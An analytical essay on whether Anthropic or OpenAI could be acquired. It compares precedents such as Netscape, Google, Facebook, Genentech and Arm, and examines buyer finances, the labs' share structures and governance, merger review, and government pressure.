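Netscape's browser revenue peaked at $54.2 million in the third quarter of 1996. It fell to $11.5 million by the last quarter of 1997 and to zero in early 1998, according to the Department of Justice's *Netscape Client Revenue, Browser + Subscription, 95Q1 To 98Q1*, an exhibit from the government's antitrust case against Microsoft. Netscape announced in January 1998 that the browser would be free for everyone (Netscape, 1998).

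Besides its browser, Netscape mainly sold server software to companies and ran a busy website. CNNfn's *Netscape misses target* (1998) gives total revenue of $125.3 million for the last quarter of 1997, up from $115.2 million a year earlier. Revenue from everything except the browser rose from about $63 million to $114 million, which more than made up for the fall in browser revenue. But Netscape had planned for faster growth. It lost $20.8 million that quarter, before one-time charges, and began laying off staff.

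The online service AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998 for $4.2 billion in shares (the Los Angeles Times' *AOL, Netscape to Create Web Commerce Giant*). AOL's share price then rose so much that the payment was worth $9.6 billion when the deal closed in March 1999 (the Los Angeles Times' *With Netscape Stockholders' OK, AOL Completes $9.6-Billion Buy*, 1999). Netscape's market value had been about $1.6 billion in January 1998, less than half the price first agreed.

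Netscape's chief executive, Jim Barksdale, denied that competition with Microsoft had forced the sale to AOL. The growth of Netscape's other products partly supports him, but the browser had lost its value as a product. According to InternetNews' *AOL Acquires Netscape For $4.2 Billion*, AOL kept Internet Explorer in its software even after buying Netscape, to keep its service bundled with Windows.

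Google stayed independent in its early years partly by luck. In 1999 its founders offered to sell it to the web portal Excite for $1 million and then for $750,000, but Excite's chief executive turned them down both times (Weintraub, 2010, *Excite passed up buying Google for $750,000 in 1999*).

In the summer of 2002, Google refused an offer of roughly $3 billion from Yahoo, according to a Wired article quoted in Memex's *How Yahoo Blew It*. Google was already selling advertisements beside its search results and made a profit of $99.6 million that year, so Yahoo was offering about 30 times Google's annual earnings. The next year Google's revenue almost tripled to $961.9 million, according to CNN/Money (2004), and about 95% of it came from advertising.

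Google listed in 2004 even though it had almost half a billion dollars in cash. Tech Monitor (2004) explains that the company had grown so large that American rules required it to publish its accounts whether or not it listed. Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* warned that the usual structure of a public company "may jeopardize the independence" of Google. The founders kept shares with ten times the votes of those sold to the public, which gave them an effective veto (Sun Journal (2004)).

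Microsoft also had a search engine, and most people reached Google through Microsoft's browser. But Microsoft couldn't undercut Google as it had undercut Netscape, because Google's search was already free. To take Google's revenue, Microsoft had to win over users who could return to Google by typing its address. Rivals can't undercut the free version of ChatGPT either. They could undercut Anthropic, which charges for its product as Netscape did, but giving away a good AI model would cost them far more than giving away a browser cost Microsoft.

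### YouTube and Facebook

YouTube opened to the public in 2005. By the summer of 2006, its users were watching more than 100 million videos a day, but it had very little revenue. Streaming the videos reportedly cost about $1 million a month, and investors had put in only about $11.5 million. Film studios and record companies could also sue over clips that users had copied without permission.

Google's own video site had attracted far fewer users than YouTube. In October 2006, Google agreed to buy YouTube for $1.65 billion in shares, and it held some of them back to cover legal claims. Viacom, which owned MTV, sued Google for $1 billion five months later.

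After buying YouTube, Google could afford the lawsuits and the computing while YouTube built up its advertising. YouTube's ads brought in $15.1 billion in 2019, about nine times the purchase price. Its founders might have reached that point alone, but selling was safer because they would have needed investors willing to cover growing costs and a lawsuit for years.

Yahoo offered a similar amount, $1 billion, for Facebook the same year, but Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't consider it, according to TechSpot's *What Went Wrong With Yahoo!?*. Facebook also lacked a mature advertising business, but its text and photographs cost much less to store and send than video.

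| Facebook | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $153 million | −$124 million |
| 2008 | $272 million | −$55 million |
| 2009 | $777 million | +$262 million |
| 2011 | $3,711 million | +$1,756 million |

Facebook covered its funding gap with outside investment, including $240 million that Microsoft paid in 2007 for a 1.6% stake, which valued the company at $15 billion. Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of the board seats and later most of the votes, so investors who would have liked a quick profit couldn't make him sell the company.

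In 2008 Yahoo, which had earlier tried to buy both Google and Facebook, rejected a $44.6 billion bid from Microsoft that was 62% above Yahoo's market value. *Marissa Mayer's predecessors at Yahoo* (Akhtar and Krasnove, 2012) says that investors never forgave co-founder Jerry Yang for the refusal. Yahoo stayed independent for another nine years but lost users and advertisers to Google and Facebook throughout. In 2017 Verizon bought its main internet business for about $4.5 billion, a tenth of what Microsoft had offered for the whole company.

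### Genentech and Roche

The biotechnology company Genentech was partly owned for 19 years by the Swiss drug maker Roche, a much larger company. Genentech is the closest precedent for a research company whose biggest shareholder is also its commercial partner.

Robert Swanson co-founded Genentech in 1976 to make medicines by altering the genes of living cells. By 1989 it had $400 million in revenue, but its new heart-attack drug had sold less than investors expected, and its shares had fallen from more than $60 in 1987 to about $22. The company also had to pay for years of research and clinical trials before its next drugs could earn anything.

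The Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Drug Firm Buys Majority of Genentech Stock* (1990) reported that Roche agreed in February 1990 to pay $2.1 billion for 60% of Genentech. Genentech received only $492 million of this, for new shares. The rest went to existing shareholders, who sold half their shares for $36 each, 65% above the market price. Roche took 2 of the 13 board seats and promised not to interfere. It also got the right to buy the remaining shares at a set price until 1995.

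When Roche's right to buy the rest of Genentech was about to expire, the two companies replaced it with a new one that lasted until 1999. Roche could buy the remaining shares at a price that rose to $82.50 each, which limited how much other shareholders could gain if Genentech's research succeeded. Those shareholders could eventually make Roche buy their shares for $60 each, which protected them if the research failed.

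Roche used its right in June 1999 and owned all of Genentech for a little over three weeks. In July it sold 22 million shares to the public at $97 each, and in October another 20 million at $143.50, as Welch reported in the trade publication BioWorld. The two sales raised about $5 billion, all of which went to Roche. After a third sale in 2000, Roche owned just under 60% of Genentech.

Genentech was a listed company again, but its independence depended on Roche's restraint. Genentech's *2001 Form 10-K Annual Report* (2002) describes a board with two Roche directors, three independent directors and one Genentech employee. Roche could demand seats in proportion to its shares at any time, and its directors could veto large acquisitions and most sales of new shares. To merge fully with Genentech, Roche had to win a majority of the other shareholders' votes or pay a price that two investment banks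 considered fair.

Roche also had the right to sell Genentech's drugs outside the United States. For each drug it chose, it paid at least half of the development costs and a royalty of 12.5% to 15% of sales. The right would not extend to new drugs after 2015.

The arrangement worked well for both companies. Genentech developed the cancer drugs Avastin, Herceptin and Rituxan, which became Roche's three best sellers. By 2007 Genentech's products made up 28% of Roche's sales, according to Pink Sheet's *Roche's High Stakes Gambit For Genentech*.

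That success gave Roche reasons to end the arrangement. Steve Krognes, who worked on the takeover at Roche and later became Genentech's finance chief, explained them in a talk that Knowledge at Wharton reported. Roche expected Genentech to demand much better terms when the overseas rights ran out in 2015, or to sell its drugs abroad itself. The two companies had begun to compete for the same customers. Roche also couldn't use Genentech's growing cash reserves, although it owned most of the company.

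In July 2008 Roche offered $89 a share, or $43.7 billion, for the 44% of Genentech it didn't own. Genentech's chief executive, Arthur Levinson, heard about the offer only hours before the public did. A committee of independent directors rejected it and later asked for $112 a share. No rival bidder could help the committee, because Roche wouldn't sell its majority stake.

Roche wanted to buy Genentech before the results of an Avastin trial, due in April 2009, because good results would have made the company too expensive. The financial crisis had made banks reluctant to lend, so Roche raised $16 billion from bond investors before it had a deal. In January it took a lower offer of $86.50 a share directly to shareholders. The two companies settled on $95 a share, or $46.8 billion, in March, and the trial later failed.

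Waiting had been expensive for Roche. The 1990 deal valued Genentech at $3.5 billion, and the 2009 deal valued it at about $106 billion. Roche paid $95 each to buy back shares it had sold in 1999 for about $12 and $18, adjusted for later share splits.

Genentech's research group continued as a separate centre within Roche, much as DeepMind did within Google (Associated Press (2009)). The centre's head reported directly to Roche's chief executive, and Roche moved its American headquarters to Genentech's site. *Not Business as Usual*, Genentech's own account, says that Roche kept its promise to preserve Genentech's culture, but also says that many influential employees left. Levinson and the head of product development were among them.

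Roche bought a majority of Genentech when the company was weak and the rest after it had become strong. A lab with a powerful partner can therefore lose its independence even when it is doing well. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology run out in 2032, which could give it a reason to seek control, as Roche had when its agreement with Genentech was due to expire in 2015. But Microsoft owns far less than half of OpenAI, so it couldn't block other bidders. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes.

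### Arm and TSMC

Some companies have avoided takeover by larger rivals because they supply all of them. The British company Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to chip makers, which pay a fee and then a royalty on each chip. Nearly every smartphone has an Arm-based processor, including those with chips designed by Apple, Samsung and Qualcomm.

The Japanese investment company SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for $32 billion. Arm's customers had little reason to object, since SoftBank didn't make chips. In September 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to the chipmaker Nvidia for $40 billion in cash and shares. Several of Arm's customers competed with Nvidia and objected to the sale. Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone on equal terms.

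Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened detailed investigations into Nvidia's plan to buy Arm from SoftBank, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop it. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal two months later, and SoftBank kept a $1.25 billion deposit. Arm listed on the Nasdaq in September 2023 at a value of about $54 billion. SoftBank kept about 90% of the shares, while Apple, Google, Nvidia, Samsung and other customers agreed to buy small stakes.

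Arm therefore isn't independent in the plainest sense, because SoftBank still controls it. What the customers and regulators protected was its neutrality.

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. Morris Chang started it in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government and the Dutch electronics company Philips, and promised that it would never sell chips of its own. Apple, Nvidia and AMD can therefore give TSMC their designs without helping a competitor.

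TSMC has also stayed independent, even though each generation of its technology costs billions more than the last. In 2024 it spent about $30 billion on factories and equipment, a third of its $90 billion revenue, and still kept about 40% of revenue as net profit. Few rivals can make the most advanced chips, so customers pay enough to fund the next factory. By contrast, Anthropic spent nearly 60% of its third-quarter revenue on computing, and its rivals catch up within months.

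Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to stay out of its customers' markets, and both already compete with some of their customers. So their customers would have less to lose from a sale to a platform company than Arm's customers had. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google would each have reason to oppose a sale to one of the others.

### How far these cases apply to AI labs

Famous cases are a biased sample. People retell the story of Facebook's refusal to sell because Facebook became enormous. If 100 start-ups turned down good offers, and 5 became giants while the rest sold later for less or closed, the 5 would appear in most books about the subject. Groupon, which sells discount vouchers, is a less successful example. It refused about $6 billion from Google in 2010 and stayed independent, but two years later it was worth less than half that amount.

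The labs are also worth far more than any of these companies were. Vodafone's purchase of the German phone company Mannesmann in 2000, for roughly $180 billion, is usually cited as the largest takeover between companies without a common owner. At its early December share price, Anthropic is worth more than ten times that amount.

No company has been taken over while it was worth $1 trillion, but few companies have been worth that much. Since Apple reached that value in 2018, these companies have spent a combined total of roughly 50 years there. At the ordinary rate of 5.64% a year, nearly three of them would be expected to have disappeared, and the chance of seeing none disappear would be only about 5%. The true rate for companies this large is therefore probably lower. However, most of them had very large profits, which neither lab has.

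Size protects a company from takeover only while its share price stays high. Genentech's shares had lost almost two thirds of their value before Roche's first purchase, and Netscape's had fallen about 80% from their peak by January 1998. But if Anthropic's shares fell 80% from their record of $124.17, the company would still be worth about $450 billion on a fully diluted basis, more than twice what Vodafone paid for Mannesmann.

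The labs also need far more capital than Google did in its early years. Google raised about $25 million in the months after Excite turned it down, according to Today I Found Out's *Excite Had a Chance to Buy Google for $750K, But Turned It Down* (2013). Anthropic spent that much on computing every six hours in the third quarter. Google could take a couple of years to find a way to make money, but a frontier lab that paused for that long would fall behind its competitors.

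On the other hand, the labs already have far more revenue. Anthropic takes in as much in three days as Netscape did in all of 1997, and its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Google's quarterly revenue took about a year to double before its listing. But fast growth is only limited reassurance, because Netscape's revenue grew by 54% in 1997 while its browser business was collapsing.

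### What went with a sale

| Company | Covered its costs? | Large rival with a similar free or bundled product? | Who could decide, and what they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape, 1998 | No | Yes, Microsoft | Board and shareholders; a sale | Sold to AOL |
| Google, 2002 | Yes | Yes, Microsoft and Yahoo | Founders and early investors; independence | Stayed separate |
| YouTube, 2006 | No | Yes, Google | Founders and investors; a sale | Sold to Google |
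| Facebook, 2006 | Not until 2009 | Yes, later Google | Founder; independence | Stayed separate |
| Genentech, 1990 | Yes | No | Board and shareholders; a partner | Sold 60% to Roche |
| Yahoo, 2008 | Yes | Yes, Google | Board; independence | Sold nine years later |
| Genentech, 2009 | Yes, easily | No | Roche; a merger | Fully absorbed |
| Arm, 2020 | Yes | No | SoftBank; a sale | Regulators objected |

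Competition from a strong rival with a free product is a poor predictor of whether a company will stay independent. Microsoft's Internet Explorer ruined Netscape's browser business, and Microsoft Teams helped push Slack towards a sale. But Google faced free search engines from the start, and Facebook survived Google+, which Google promoted to its existing users and closed in 2019. Free rivals did the most damage where customers had been paying for the same kind of product.

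A great need for capital doesn't by itself predict a sale, since TSMC needed more than all the others and stayed independent. YouTube struggled because its costs came years before its revenue. Profits didn't always protect a company from being bought, since Genentech's were part of what attracted Roche.

The best predictor of whether a company was sold was whether the people who controlled it wanted to sell. When they did, the sale went ahead in every case except Arm's, and when a founder with firm control refused, the company stayed independent. Those wishes partly depended on how the business was doing, since founders are more likely to refuse when it is going well. Yahoo's board also refused, but its business then declined until a sale looked attractive.

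Control gave Google and Facebook time, but they also needed money to stay independent. Google had profits, while Facebook needed investors for only a few years. Facebook's operating loss fell from 81 cents per dollar of revenue in 2007 to 20 cents in 2008, and then disappeared. OpenAI's operating loss was still growing relative to its revenue in the first half of 2026, and the company expects several more years of losses.

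## Who could buy a leading lab, and who could refuse

Anthropic and OpenAI have each split the power to accept or refuse a sale among several groups. A buyer would also need approval from competition authorities and probably from its own shareholders, and it would have to pay more than a trillion dollars.

### What the buyers could pay

The table covers seven possible American buyers. The market values are from the end of 2025, except SpaceX's, which is from its listing in June 2026. Cash and free cash flow come from each company's accounts for its 2025 financial year (for Nvidia, the year to January 2026), except SpaceX's cash, which is from September 2026. The last column shows what percentage of the combined company the buyer's existing shareholders would own if the buyer paid $1.5 trillion in new shares.

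| Buyer | Market value | Cash and securities | Free cash flow | Existing owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $4.5 trillion | $63 billion | $97 billion | 75% |
| Apple | $4.0 trillion | $132 billion | $99 billion | 73% |
| Alphabet | $3.8 trillion | $127 billion | $73 billion | 72% |
| Microsoft | $3.6 trillion | $95 billion | $72 billion | 71% |
| Amazon | $2.5 trillion | $123 billion | $11 billion | 63% |
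| SpaceX | $1.8 trillion | $51 billion | Negative | 54% |
| Meta | $1.7 trillion | $82 billion | $44 billion | 53% |

None of them could pay in cash. Together the seven held about $670 billion, less than half the $1.5 trillion price. If Apple borrowed the full amount at 5%, it would pay $75 billion a year in interest, three quarters of its free cash flow.

A buyer would therefore have to pay mostly in shares. Apple would issue $1.5 trillion in new shares, leaving its current shareholders with $4 trillion of a $5.5 trillion company. Each existing share would have a claim on 27% less profit until Anthropic became profitable. Apple's shareholders would have to believe that Anthropic's future profits were worth more than a quarter of the iPhone business.

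Share prices have moved a good deal since the end of 2025, and Nvidia's fell by almost half in six weeks this autumn. The buyer's existing shareholders would own 57% of the combined company if the buyer were worth $2 trillion, and 67% if it were worth $3 trillion.

Most of these companies also have less spare cash than they did. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that spending on data centres has pushed Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow below zero. In June, Google was already planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI work, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The exception is Apple, which builds far less.

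Google and Amazon would save a little because they already own part of Anthropic. Google's stake was worth $147 billion at the listing price, so Google would need to issue about $1.35 trillion of shares to buy the rest, and its existing shareholders would keep 74% of the combined company instead of 72%.

The buyer's shareholders could refuse too. Under Nasdaq's rules, a company must hold a shareholder vote before it issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones for a purchase. At this price, all seven would need such a vote if those rules applied to them. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold most of the votes and could approve the deal themselves. Alphabet could also pay in non-voting shares, which would leave its founders in control. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would have to persuade investment funds.

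### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic calls its structure "novel". It separates the right to profits from the right to vote, and voting on general matters from voting for directors.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of general votes | Right to profits | Special terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% in total | Yes | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% | No | Ends if too few founders remain |
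| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | No | Votes on a few specified matters |
| N | Amazon, Google and other partners | None | Yes | Usually becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

Classes F and T have one share each. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that new Class A shares don't dilute the Class F share. The founders therefore keep 50.1% of the general vote however much stock Anthropic sells. They would keep it even if they gave away 98% of their own shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

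A hostile bidder could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose every general vote. Buying Amazon's and Google's stakes wouldn't help, because those would become Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the vote.

The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus. The four trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). They have no financial stake in the company, so a high price gives them no personal reason to agree to a sale.

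### Who would have to approve a sale of Anthropic

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a merger normally needs approval from the board and then from shareholders holding a majority of the votes. The directors elected by the trust could block a sale in the board vote, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote.

The trust may have further powers. Shortly before the prospectus came out, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block major decisions under terms that Anthropic hadn't published. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, found that the charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to warn the trust before most of its shares were transferred.

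Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that power covers a sale, founders who wanted to sell could ask employees to help them overcome a reluctant board's opposition. Class E shares earn nothing in a takeover, but many employees also own ordinary shares and would profit from a high bid.

The seven founders vote their share as a group. They are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic often calls a co-founder, has no say in how the group votes, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

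If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders want to accept a bid, three want to reject it and one won't choose. If 70% of Class A votes favour the bid, 70% of Class F votes also count in favour, and the bid wins. If the seventh founder had opposed it too, the bid would have lost with at most 35% of the total vote. A bidder that already owned a lot of Class A shares would therefore have real influence in a deadlock. If Amazon and Google both sold their stakes to the same outsider, those stakes would make up roughly a third of Class A.

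The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the general vote, which elects three directors. The trust would still elect the other four, because its share has no expiry date. A bidder who won over the public shareholders would therefore still need the support of the trust's directors. The founders can confidentially name ranked successors, which may preserve their influence after some of them leave.

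Even a buyer that got everyone's agreement would want the trust's share abolished, because the trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors and the buyer would otherwise own the company without controlling it. Fortune (2026) gives the example of Unilever, which accepted an independent board with authority over Ben & Jerry's social mission when it bought the ice cream maker in 2000. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Seven American states then withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, which couldn't easily remove the board. Under Anthropic's charter before the listing, turning the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other share classes.

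### What directors owe a bidder

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so they have to weigh a public purpose and the interests of the people they affect alongside profit. Anthropic's purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The difference matters most when a high bid arrives. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth, so the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the buyer's character and plans as well as the price.

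A board doesn't have to refuse, however. It could decide that selling to a rich owner would serve the mission better than staying independent without enough computing power, and a court would be unlikely to second-guess an informed decision by directors with nothing to gain from it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Nobody has tested this corporate form on this scale. Before Anthropic listed, the best-known public examples were much smaller companies, such as the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade.

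### OpenAI's foundation

Formally, control of OpenAI is simpler. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An outsider who bought all the other shares still couldn't appoint any directors.

In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, and its board unanimously refused.

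The foundation's powers rest partly on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. Both let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on conditions:

- The foundation keeps its power over the board of the business.
- On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
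- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- OpenAI has to tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

A buyer would need to change at least the first of these conditions, and the attorneys general could go to court if they thought the foundation was giving up control too cheaply. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, the foundation's shares are worth $325 billion, not counting the value of its power to choose the board.

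It is harder to predict how firmly the foundation would resist a bid. Most of its directors also sit on the board of the business. Stokel-Walker quotes Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, as saying it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two directors who sit only on the foundation's board are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

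Musk also sued to undo OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the restructuring stood. Because the case was decided on timing, it gives little guidance on how a court would rule if the foundation later agreed to sell control.

Microsoft can't appoint OpenAI's directors either, but its licence to OpenAI's technology makes OpenAI less attractive to other buyers. The licence runs until 2032, so if Google or Amazon bought OpenAI before then, their competitor Microsoft could still use the models.

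### How regulators judge a merger

American law forbids a purchase if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Companies have to wait to complete large deals while officials investigate. The Justice Department or the FTC normally has to persuade a judge to block a deal.

Officials often start by measuring concentration, which they do by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. Under guidelines from 2023, they presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this total by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. When two companies merge, the total rises by twice the product of their shares. Suppose Anthropic had 40% of the sales of frontier models to businesses and Google had 20%. A merger would add 2 × 40 × 20 = 1,600 points, sixteen times the 100-point threshold. If Apple, with no such sales, bought Anthropic, the total wouldn't change.

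Regulators would scrutinize Apple too, because they also consider whether a buyer could use one product to harm competitors of another. Apple could give Claude privileges on the iPhone that it denied to ChatGPT. Amazon could stop supplying Claude to Microsoft's cloud customers, and Nvidia could supply its own lab first when chips were scarce. Regulators raised a similar concern when Nvidia tried to buy Arm.

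The European Commission asks whether a merger would "significantly impede effective competition", and Britain's CMA applies a test close to the American one. Both can prohibit a merger without first going to court. The CMA blocked Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision in April 2023, then allowed it that October after Microsoft gave up some streaming rights. The purchase took 21 months.

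Undoing a purchase years later is much harder than stopping it beforehand. Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion and WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion, and the FTC let both deals through. In 2020 the FTC sued to undo them, arguing that Facebook had bought companies it feared as competitors. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025 because it hadn't proved that Meta still had a monopoly. By then people were spending much of their time on TikTok and YouTube, which he counted as competitors. The FTC has appealed.

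The ruling suggests that a buyer would face little risk of losing a lab once a deal had closed, especially in a market where the leading products change every few months. It doesn't mean that Meta could now buy OpenAI, because the FTC had to prove a present monopoly, which is harder than showing that a proposed merger may reduce competition. Regulators therefore have to act early, when they know least about how the market will develop.

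### Foreign buyers and the American government

Few foreign buyers could afford either lab. Norway's oil fund has about $2 trillion, but its rules limit it to 10% of the votes in any company. Gulf state funds are rich enough to buy large stakes but not a whole lab at these prices. OpenAI has sought their money.

A foreign buyer would also need approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews purchases for national security risks. The president can block a deal on its advice. A small stake without votes or access to technology is usually acceptable, but control of a frontier lab almost certainly wouldn't be, even for a buyer from an allied country. President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025, even though steel is much less sensitive than AI.

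President Trump allowed that deal five months later in return for a "golden share", which gives the government a veto over decisions such as moving U.S. Steel's headquarters or closing plants. In August 2025 the government also took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. It could seek a similar veto or stake in a lab that needed money or permission for a merger.

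Seizing a lab would be harder. When President Truman took over steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners for property it takes, so nationalising Anthropic would cost about as much as buying it.

The government can put pressure on a lab without owning any of it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August a California court had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the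 company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Anthropic's sales grew enormously during the dispute, so the designation hasn't forced it to look for a buyer. But the same designation could do more damage to a lab already short of customers. A bidder with good relations at the Pentagon could also tell the lab's shareholders that a change of owner might end the dispute. A government that wanted a particular company to own a lab could put pressure on the lab and then quickly approve that company's bid.

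### A friendly bid for Anthropic

Suppose Apple offered about $2.7 trillion of its own shares for Anthropic, 30% above the early December price. If Apple were still worth $4 trillion, its current shareholders would own only 60% of the combined company.

Apple's shareholders might refuse at this stage. Apple pays Google a reported $1 billion a year for the model behind Siri, and $2.7 trillion would cover that fee for 2,700 years, so the purchase makes sense only if Apple wants Anthropic's whole business.

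If they accepted, the founders would have to decide next. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the 30% premium would be worth $8.2 billion to each. They have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with $1.6 billion of the gain. But each founder's remaining 20% is already worth more than $5 billion without a sale, so they would probably care more about keeping control than about the extra money. Anthropic has enough cash to let them refuse. If the founders accepted, the trust's directors would have to agree too.

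A review as long as Activision's would be awkward because Anthropic's share price changes so fast. If Apple and Anthropic agreed in advance on the number of Apple shares that Anthropic's shareholders would receive, one side would probably regret the terms long before the deal closed.

Google would face the same refusals and a much harder competition case. A friendly takeover of Anthropic at today's price is very unlikely, mainly because the founders do not need to sell.

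### A rescue after a 70% fall

A 70% fall would reduce Anthropic's value to about $620 billion, or $34 a share. Several platform companies could then afford it. Apple could pay a 30% premium in shares, and its existing shareholders would still own 83% of the combined company, or 71% if Apple's own value had halved in the same slump. But Anthropic's founders would keep the same votes, and its present cash would equal 40% of its reduced market value. It would need a rescue only if most of that cash were also gone.

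OpenAI is the more likely candidate for a rescue because it already depends on new investment. If its value fell 70% from its latest valuation, it would be worth $375 billion. Microsoft, if it still owned about a quarter of OpenAI, could buy the rest for some $280 billion. If Microsoft paid in new shares at their price at the end of 2025, its existing shareholders would still own 93% of Microsoft.

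On top of the purchase price, a buyer of OpenAI would take on about $730 billion of computing contracts and a business that expected to use $57 billion of cash in 2027. Microsoft is better placed than other buyers because $250 billion of those contracts are with Microsoft itself. It would still have to deal with about $480 billion promised to Oracle, Amazon and others.

Competition authorities are more lenient about the purchase of a company that would otherwise close. American officials accept this "failing firm" argument only if the company can't pay its debts, couldn't reorganise in bankruptcy and has looked for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. OpenAI would have difficulty meeting the second condition, because it could probably survive bankruptcy as a smaller business with fewer computing contracts. To meet the third, it would have to approach other buyers, such as Apple,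 before accepting an offer from Microsoft. In Britain, the CMA decided in 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control, so it could open a new review if Microsoft tried to take control.

A sale of OpenAI would need the foundation's consent as long as the company could pay its bills. If OpenAI went bankrupt, a judge could approve a sale over shareholders' objections, and lenders and suppliers would be paid before shareholders. OpenAI could also ask the court to release it from contracts, leaving suppliers with claims for damages. The same rules would apply to Anthropic, because the special shares that protect it from a bidder would not protect it from its creditors.

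Bankruptcy might suit a buyer that wanted OpenAI's models and staff without all of its contracts. A buyer that waited for bankruptcy could lose researchers before the sale, but Microsoft's licence makes that risk smaller for it than for other bidders. The foundation would get its best terms by negotiating before OpenAI's cash ran out, while it could still refuse an offer and other buyers had time to bid.
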